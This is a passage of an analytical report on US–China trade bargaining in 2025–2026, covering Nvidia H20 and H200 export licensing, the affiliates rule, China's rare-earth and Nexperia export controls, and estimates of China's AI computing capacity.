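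The evidence that Washington withdrew this restriction because of Chinese retaliation is unusually strong, since the responsible official described the exchange before it happened. Washington also gave up no restriction that it had in place before May. But the halt was expensive for the suppliers. China provided about 16 per cent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 per cent of Cadence's, and Synopsys withdrew its annual forecast. A long halt would also have sent Chinese customers to local firms such as Empyrean, whose tools few of them had previously trusted for advanced chips.

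### The H20 returns, for a fee

In mid-July, Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the H20 a negotiating chip that Washington had used in Geneva and London, although he had told senators in June that there was no exchange of AI chips for rare earths.

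The officials' July statements are strong evidence that China's controls contributed to the reversal. But Huang, who had argued for months that the ban handed the Chinese market to Huawei, had met Trump a few days earlier. Lutnick also gave a commercial reason, saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The record shows that Washington traded the H20, but not that it would have kept the ban if China had not restricted magnet exports.

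In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips in China. He said that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down. According to Fortune (2025), Bessent was soon presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

The payment would have come to $1.2 billion on the $8 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in a quarter. Its legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for processing a licence application. Nvidia told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The company also warned that paying might expose it to lawsuits.

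The payment hardly mattered, because China did not want the chips on those terms. In its August filing, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said that it had received licences for some Chinese customers but had not shipped any H20s under them. Chinese regulators had summoned the company in July to explain whether the H20 had a hidden remote-control function, which Nvidia denied. They then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. By November, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reported that Beijing had barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI processors, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to practically nothing.

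A country that turns down relief from a restriction evidently either could bear the restriction or expected the relief to be short-lived. Both may have been true of China. The ban had shown Chinese companies that Washington could block sales of a previously legal chip overnight, and the July reversal did nothing to reassure them that it would not happen again.

### The affiliates rule and the October controls

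Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary, as Huawei had tried to do. On 29 September BIS closed this route with the affiliates rule, or 50 per cent rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule adds the listed firms' stakes together. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), two listed firms hold 30 and 20 per cent of a company, so it is restricted even though neither controls it alone.

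The rule required exporters to identify their customers' owners as well as the customers themselves. BIS expected it to create only modest paperwork. In the notice that later suspended the rule (Federal Register, 2025), it estimated that a year's suspension would save 245 licence applications. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, because many exporters would drop a doubtful customer without applying for a licence.

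Beijing retaliated ten days later. On 9 October it added five more rare earths to its controls and restricted battery materials, industrial diamonds and processing technology. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, much as the American foreign direct product rule did for chips. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, or $1,000 in a $1 million machine. By comparison, the American rule that let TSMC go on supplying Huawei in 2019 had a general threshold of 25 per cent. China's commerce ministry also said it would decide case by case on applications connected with logic chips of 14 nanometres or below.

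Trump responded by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, but he carried out neither. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October controls, both for a year. The broadest Chinese measure, the 0.1 per cent rule, had not been due to take effect until 1 December. So China got what it wanted largely at the threat stage, where Drezner expected most successful coercion to happen.

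The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). In its notice, BIS did not mention minerals and said only that it would go on evaluating American interests. But the matching dates leave little doubt that the United States suspended the rule in exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions, and Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) states this plainly.

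The truce also cut the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, and China cancelled an additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods. China suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States that it had imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip rules of that month. These metals are used in specialised chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition.

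| US step in 2025 | What happened to it | Evidence that retaliation was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April | Traded: licences from August, with a 15 per cent payment | Strong, from Lutnick and Bessent, but Nvidia had lobbied for the same result |
| Halt on chip-design software, May | Withdrawn on 2 July | Very strong: Lutnick described the exchange in advance |
| Affiliates rule, September | Suspended on 10 November | Strong: matching terms and dates, though BIS gave no reason |
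| Threatened 100 per cent tariff and software ban, October | Never imposed | Strong: Trump made the threats in reply to China's controls and dropped them when China suspended those controls |
| Ban on Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips | Kept | None: it survived China's retaliation |

The truce also left the 2023 chip thresholds unchanged, although in December 2025 Trump offered to license the H200, a chip well above them. China kept its April licensing system for the seven rare earths, so Beijing could still slow shipments whenever it chose.

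### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips. Many cost a few cents each, and a car contains hundreds of them. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule applied to Nexperia from the day the rule took effect.

The next day, 30 September, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block decisions about moving Nexperia's assets. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put an independent administrator in charge of Wingtech's voting rights. Wingtech remained the owner, although press reports often call this a seizure. The Dutch government said it wanted to stop Zhang from shifting operations to China. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost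 certainly need a new chief executive to be exempt from the restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October China stopped Nexperia's exports of finished chips (Jacobs, 2025, *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*). About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from its packaging plant in Dongguan, where workers mount pieces of silicon from Europe in cases and test them. Manufacturers can buy similar chips elsewhere, but carmakers test each part before using it, and a missing ten-cent transistor can stop a production line. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada.

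China began to allow exports again in early November, after Busan, and the Dutch minister suspended his order later that month, but Nexperia remained divided. Its European headquarters had already stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid for them. The European side planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and aimed to source 90 per cent of its production outside China by mid-2026. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reported that the Chinese unit had found other wafers and restarted the plant.

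In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan under China's law against foreign sanctions (Evertiq, *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership*, 2026). In November Nexperia demanded $2 billion from Wingtech, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). The Dutch court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech the same month.

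Carmakers that had no part in the dispute lost production, and China's export stop showed that old, cheap chips can be a chokepoint too. Using this chokepoint was unusually wasteful, because each half of Nexperia spent the following year learning to operate without the other, and neither government could then repeat the threat with the same force.

### Comparing the chokepoints

China's position in minerals looks at least as concentrated as the West's position in chips. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) gives US Geological Survey estimates for gallium, graphite and antimony. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) cites no source for its figures on rare earths and magnets, but they match the International Energy Agency's estimates for 2024. The last column applies the earlier formula, 1/(1 − w),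 for a buyer that loses suppliers with a share w.

| Good | Share | Rise in effective cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium (primary, low-purity) | China 99% | 100 times |
| Rare-earth magnets | China 94% | 17 times |
| Refined rare earths | China 91% | 11 times |
| Natural graphite | China about 80% | 5 times |
| Antimony (mined) | China 36% | 1.6 times |
| Chipmaking equipment | United States and allies about 90% | 10 times |

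The multiples are rough because world shares only approximate what a particular buyer spends, and in the first months of a ban the alternatives are worse than the formula assumes. Estimates also vary, and Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) puts China's share of rare-earth processing capacity at 85 per cent, which would lower that multiple from 11 to 7. Gallium still stands out because one country supplies nearly all of it, whereas the share in chipmaking equipment belongs to several countries that have to agree on restrictions.

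Camba's *The Burn and the Choke* (2026), the fullest comparison of the two countries' leverage, argues that America's would last longer if both governments used theirs to the limit. Chip technology keeps advancing, so a fixed restriction hurts more each year, while a mineral shortage raises prices, which helps fund new mines. Western firms also developed rare-earth refining decades ago and largely abandoned it because China was cheaper. Camba expects new plants in the United States, Canada, Australia, Norway and Japan to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s, though more slowly for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium.

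His main precedent is Japan, which diversified its suppliers after China cut off rare earths during a dispute in 2010. Japan is less encouraging than he suggests, because it still bought roughly 60 per cent of its rare earths from China afterwards, down from about 90 per cent. That is a big improvement by the formula above, from 10 times to 2.5, but it took a rich and determined government more than a decade.

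Camba also thinks China's mineral controls are imprecise, because a ban makes materials scarcer and more expensive for China's own factories. He cites a 40 per cent jump in a Chinese benchmark price in August 2025. An outright ban would be imprecise, but China mostly used licences, which let officials choose the element, the country and even the customer, and it still forbids exports to American military users. The October rules were less precise and threatened European and Asian manufacturers who had no dispute with Beijing. American controls also vary in precision. The TPP thresholds target particular chips, while the affiliates rule covered thousands of companies that BIS had never examined.

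Neither side could fully enforce its export controls. After China banned antimony sales to the United States, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose to unusual levels, and much of it probably came from China.

The two governments' controls differ most in how much their own firms lose. China exported 41,892 tonnes of rare-earth magnets from January to August 2026, of which 9.6 per cent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, according to a trade journal cited in *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). At $50 a kilogram, which is a guess at the average price, those magnets would have earned Chinese firms about $200 million in eight months. Nvidia lost $10.5 billion of H20 sales in less than half that time. In the earlier model, China's C was tiny compared with the damage it could do, as Japan's was when it restricted hydrogen fluoride in 2019.

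Camba's answer about endurance doesn't explain 2025, though it may well be right. Carmakers hold only weeks or months of magnets, and a plant closure makes the news the same day. Restricting AI chips leaves China a little further behind each quarter, and that lag is hard to observe. A president deciding this month whether to extend a truce will give more weight to the damage that arrives first. Camba himself grants that China's threat got the affiliates rule suspended.

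### Were the controls for sale?

Critics thought the H20 deal had damaged the whole policy. In July 2025 a group of 20 former officials and security experts, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to reverse it, arguing that the H20 was a powerful chip for running AI models. After Trump announced the 15 per cent payment, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi said the payment signalled to China and America's allies that "American national security principles are negotiable for the right fee".

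Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the argument from the allies' side. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan plan their industries around American rules, which had become "inconsistent and mercurial". The think tank blames both administrations for treating chips as a valuable asset to restrict or bargain with. CoCom's European members had made a similar complaint. It is awkward for a government to tell the Dutch that a chip is dangerous and then take a share of the revenue from selling it.

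The deal's defenders replied that Washington had given up little to get magnets it badly needed. Trump called the H20 obsolete. David Sacks, his AI adviser, argued that Huawei already made comparable chips, so the ban mainly helped Huawei. Meanwhile, magnet shipments resumed, and the government could start building its own supply. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to take a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The government later took stakes in other mineral firms.

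The claim that the deal bought time is partly right. China's controls could have closed many more factories, and no American policy in force in 2025 could have replaced the magnets within months. But the plants that Camba lists need until the early 2030s, while the truce lasted one year and then two more months. Access to the minerals was also incomplete. Squire Patton Boggs (2025), a law firm, expected China's promises to effectively remove some of the controls it had maintained since 2023. On 6 November 2026, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that China must immediately deliver the minerals it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). That year, 9.6 per cent of Chinese magnets went to the United States, the lowest share on record. American buyers may have found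 other suppliers, or China may have kept them short, and the figure alone does not show which.

The critics' case is strongest on the H20 and much weaker on the rest. The H20 requirement was supposed to keep a dangerous chip out of supercomputers "for the indefinite future", but three months later officials were selling permission to export it, though the chip had not changed. Either D had always been small, or Washington had decided that getting the magnets was worth more than restricting the chip. The software halt and the threatened October tariff were made for bargaining, and trading them away removed no protection that the United States had previously relied on. The affiliates rule is harder to classify. BIS wrote it to stop evasion, which is a reason to keep it permanently, but gave it up after six weeks.

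Under either explanation, Beijing could conclude that a credible threat to R can undo a control that Washington describes as a matter of national security. The 15 per cent payment would also have made the next ban a little less believable, because it would have given the Treasury its own reason to let sales continue.

China's leverage did not stop all new restrictions. In November 2026, days before a summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced rules against Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry said the rules violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but then extended its own concessions.

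### The truce in late 2026

On 24 September 2026 Bessent announced that the two governments would extend the truce by two months. The formal notices followed in November. As of early December 2026, the main measures stand as follows:

- The affiliates rule is suspended through 10 January 2027.
- China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds are suspended until 10 January.
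- China's ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and its stricter checks on graphite, are suspended until 27 January.
- China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths remains in force, with no expiry date.

China announced the gallium extension on 24 November, three days before the old suspension ran out. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reports that the extension covers only one clause of the December 2024 announcement. In VOA (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out that general licensing and the ban on exports for US military purposes continue.

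Beijing could have retaliated against the data-centre rules by letting the ban return automatically. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient while Washington decided how to apply the rules, and that it still had many options. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), which carried the interview, adds that Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said the short extension kept a "re-escalation switch". In a report carried by NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought that China needed to stop further export controls and that Trump was its best hope of doing so, which gave it reason to avoid a break with him.

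The American suspension works the same way. BIS wrote the return of the affiliates rule into the notice that suspended it, so the rule comes back unless officials act. This makes the threat more believable than an ordinary one, because nobody in Washington has to make a new decision to carry it out. But the same arrangement was in place when officials postponed the rule on 5 November 2026, four days before the deadline. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS again gave no substantive reason for the delay, and advises exporters to start checking their customers' owners anyway.

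The governments have several other disputes to settle before January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 per cent rate for China. From 1 January 2027 American defence contractors may no longer use magnets made in China. This will reduce China's leverage over the Pentagon if contractors can find enough magnets elsewhere. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than four weeks before the affiliates rule returns.

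## December 2025 to November 2026: the H200 offer and China's substitutes

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the truce at Busan, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, which Washington had barred from sale to China since 2022, and has more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remained off limits.

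Trump said the sales would keep American firms ahead of Chinese chipmakers by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This reversed the reasoning of 2022. By refusing to sell, Washington had given up what Hirschman called the influence effect, and it now hoped to recover it by keeping Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software. That required Chinese companies to buy the chips in large numbers for years, a decision Beijing could influence.

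### The January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, falls just under both limits, so BIS probably set them to include it. The memory limit closes the gap that had let the H20 through in 2023. Sellers still needed a licence, and officials could refuse one even if the applicant met every condition.

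The rule also caps a seller's exports of a chip to China at half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. (The introduction to the rule counts shipments and the regulation itself counts total TPP, but for a single model these are equivalent.) *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) cites an estimate that the cap would allow just under a million H200s, which implies about two million sold in the United States. American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips, so the cap will hardly grow. Sellers must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers.

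Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on American soil to confirm that the chips perform as described. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government charges its 25 per cent as a tariff when they arrive. The rule doesn't mention the tariff. A tariff on imports probably has a firmer legal basis than the 15 per cent payment for the H20, which looked like a tax on exports.

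The customer checks cover the buyer and anyone who rents the chips from it. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its customers, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia and five other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on the chips to users the seller hasn't disclosed.

Most of this depends on paperwork from companies that want the sale to go ahead. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify how a chip is used once it is in China, where shell companies can hide the real owner. A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The article also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended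 buyers, sent edits to the draft licence conditions through Nvidia. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits.

### How many chips reached China

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of December 2025, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia was asking about $27,000 per chip.

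Approvals came slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* reported that nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that, as far as he knew, the department had approved no sales. By the end of May it had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied for, counting AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* takes these figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which published them in November. Tencent had approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

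None of those H200s had arrived by mid-May, when about ten Chinese firms had American permission to buy them, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Together that was about 5 per cent of the more than 400,000 that the two companies and Alibaba had received permission in January to buy.

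Most of the rest got no further than Hong Kong. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese companies could not run them there because Hong Kong lacks the electricity, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

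Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. The Hopper generation includes the H20, H100 and H200, so the figure covers more than one product. Even if all the sales had been H200s at $27,000 each, they would have amounted to only about 89,000 chips. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may still own most of that stock, or may have booked some of the sales earlier.

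On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned that month, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips already shipped could alone explain the halt. Washington had also published stricter rules the day before, and members of Congress were pressing Nvidia about its Chinese business. The lost sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter.

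### Why Beijing turned away chips that its companies wanted

Chinese officials held emergency meetings within days of Trump's announcement. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Tang and Tran cite later reports of a 70:30 ratio in favour of domestic chips for some purchases. In January the government told technology companies to pause orders, and then limited purchases to "special circumstances". The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, eventually began approving purchases one at a time.

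China's most likely motive is to keep customers for its own chipmakers. An individual company does best by buying Nvidia processors, which are faster and run its existing programs. But if every company does that, Huawei and its smaller rivals lose the revenue they need to develop better chips, and nobody adapts software to them. Beijing can make companies share the burden of supporting Chinese chips, which none has reason to take on alone. In Park's model of the chip war, the leading country's export ban gives its customer a reason to fund a new supplier. After the United States relaxed its ban, China preserved that incentive by restricting imports itself.

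Security concerns and distrust probably also contributed to China's reluctance to buy the H200. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through American territory. The testing meant to reassure Washington may therefore have made the offer less acceptable to Beijing. The American demand to know who would use the chips remotely probably added to the distrust. China had also seen Washington ban the H20, allow it again and charge for it within about four months, which gave it reason to avoid building an industry on licensed chips.

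But Beijing did not want its best AI companies to fall behind. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, or running finished models. This division is sensible because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on a single job for weeks, so slow links, faulty chips and immature software do a lot of damage. Companies can usually split inference into many smaller jobs that weaker chips can manage. Inference is also a large and growing market for chipmakers.

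The restriction raised the price of H200s on China's unofficial market. At the end of October, a server with eight of them was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA. Given a choice, large Chinese companies were still trying to buy American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the American rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

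### The output and quality of Chinese chips

Analysts often compare chips in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The measure ignores memory and software. The table uses sales estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Most estimates run to about the end of 2025, but some for smaller firms stop earlier that year. The last column gives the average speed of the chips in each row, in H100 equivalents.

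| Chip or maker | Chips sold | H100 equivalents | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |
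| Nvidia H20, for comparison | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese total. Most of the other firms make chips about as fast as the H20, but the H20 has unusually good memory and Nvidia's software. These speeds are the makers' specifications, and ChinaTalk stresses that nobody has properly tested whether the Chinese chips reach them in use.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. Each 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, so that output would equal about 460,000 H100s. The H200s in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100s, since the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. Beijing was keeping out more computing power than it could expect from a year's production of China's best-selling advanced chip.

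In August the market researcher TrendForce projected that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, up from the roughly 50 per cent it had projected in December. Much of the increase comes from the fall in imports. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese buyers took about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which Nvidia and AMD supplied 2.36 million and domestic makers about 1.64 million. If domestic shipments grew by 83 per cent, as TrendForce forecasts for high-end chips, they would reach 3 million. At a 90 per cent share, that would make the whole market about 3.3 million chips. The two sources may define the market differently, but the calculation suggests that the market shrank, at least as measured in chips, while Chinese firms' share of it grew.

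### Manufacturing, memory and software

SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to make Huawei's processors, even without extreme ultraviolet machines. It expected SMIC's advanced production to reach 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to produce millions of pieces of silicon for its Ascend chips.

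That forecast is hard to reconcile with the reported supply of finished chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that Huawei could supply all its customers with about 750,000 chips that year. He had wanted 200,000 to train a new model and received 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last about three years. These figures come from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

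High-bandwidth memory is the most likely explanation for the difference. Huawei can no longer legally buy the most useful kinds abroad, and the stock of Samsung memory it built up before December 2024 will run out. CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker, is trying to fill the gap but probably won't produce high-bandwidth memory in large volumes before 2027 or 2028. Faulty chips also reduce the supply. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI computing, noted in 2025 that Huawei's products had many defects and that the company spread them across many developers, which made it difficult for any one developer to train a very large model.

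TSMC and Samsung had been making some of the chips that count as Chinese, to designs by Chinese companies. They relied partly on the customer's assurance that a design did not need a licence. Since November 2026 BIS has required its approval for any advanced chip above a performance threshold. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that both manufacturers then stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Chinese designers that depended on TSMC and Samsung will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

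Software problems take longer to solve. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, most large Chinese firms still depend on Nvidia's CUDA software for training. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek tried repeatedly to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. It now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 in 2027. If that works, other Chinese firms will have an example to copy.

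### DeepSeek and cheaper training

A company short of chips can also try to train its models with fewer. DeepSeek became famous for this with V3, a model released in December 2024. The company reported that the final training run used 2,048 H800s for roughly 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. The figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments, staff and buying the chips, an omission that many newspaper accounts did not mention.

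DeepSeek saved computing time in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each piece of text, because it sends the text to a few specialised parts of the network. This design is called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and worked around the chip's slow links to other chips.

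Chatham House argues from DeepSeek's success that chips are no longer the chokepoint American policymakers assume, because developers can improve models through better algorithms, better design and cheaper inference. But DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with fifty times as many chips can use those methods too. Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given standard, which helps a country that is behind, but they don't close the gap in what each side can build with all its chips. If the reports about Liang are true, he was asking for 200,000 processors less than eighteen months after training V3 on about 2,000, so efficiency evidently hadn't ended his need for hardware.

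### Evidence of training on Blackwell chips

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Indian Express reported on what is probably the same research. The study describes patterns in the weights of Chinese models, the learned numbers that the companies publish for anyone to download, as "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware. Blackwell chips support number formats that earlier Nvidia chips lack, so training on them could plausibly leave traces in the weights. American officials and news reports had already claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot used these chips.

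The fingerprints are a single line of technical evidence that other researchers still need to check, and they cannot show where the chips were. The location matters because exporting a Blackwell chip to China breaks American law, but renting one in a foreign data centre was generally legal until November 2026. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell Ultra B300s after the new American rule on overseas data centres, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, so it had either rented some or planned to. If the fingerprints are genuine, the success of recent Chinese models is weaker evidence that Chinese companies can do without the best American chips. The fingerprints would also be evidence that the ban on selling those chips to China did not keep Chinese developers from using them.

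### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk estimated the total computing power available to Chinese companies. It based its figures for licensed and domestic chips mainly on company reports. For smuggled and rented chips it used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many thousands of times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs and report the spread of results. The ranges are meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

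| Source | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

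A second estimate, by ChinaTalk, also came to about 2.8 million, based on how much computing China's AI services appear to need. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match adds only a little confidence in the figure.

Other researchers differ most on the hidden sources, smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, because it assumes that more of them were Blackwells. The central estimate would be about a third of the computing power inside China. For rented chips, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The top of that range estimates how much could be for rent, and the author thinks the bottom is closer to the truth.

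ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, because the chips are too far away. This argument is not very convincing, since chips need to exchange data quickly with each other during training, not with the customer. Chinese rules about sending data abroad are probably the larger obstacle. Rented chips are also the source of computing power most exposed to the American rule of November 2026.

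There is no comparable American total. Epoch AI puts all the computing power sold by the leading chip designers at about 20 million H100 equivalents, so Chinese companies can use about a seventh of it. If American companies own three-quarters of the world total, or 15 million, the 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China equal 12 per cent of the American figure. Adding the million that Chinese companies rent raises this to 19 per cent, although many of the rented chips belong to American companies and so are counted in both totals.

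Spending plans suggest the ratio will get worse for China. In testimony to Congress, Chan said Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Epoch AI judges that smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

### Did the controls slow China?

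Chan told Congress that China's best models trail American ones by several months, and attributes Chinese companies' shortage of computing power to both American controls and a lack of money. If Alibaba can invest about $18 billion a year and Microsoft spent $80 billion in 2025, Chinese companies would have owned far fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

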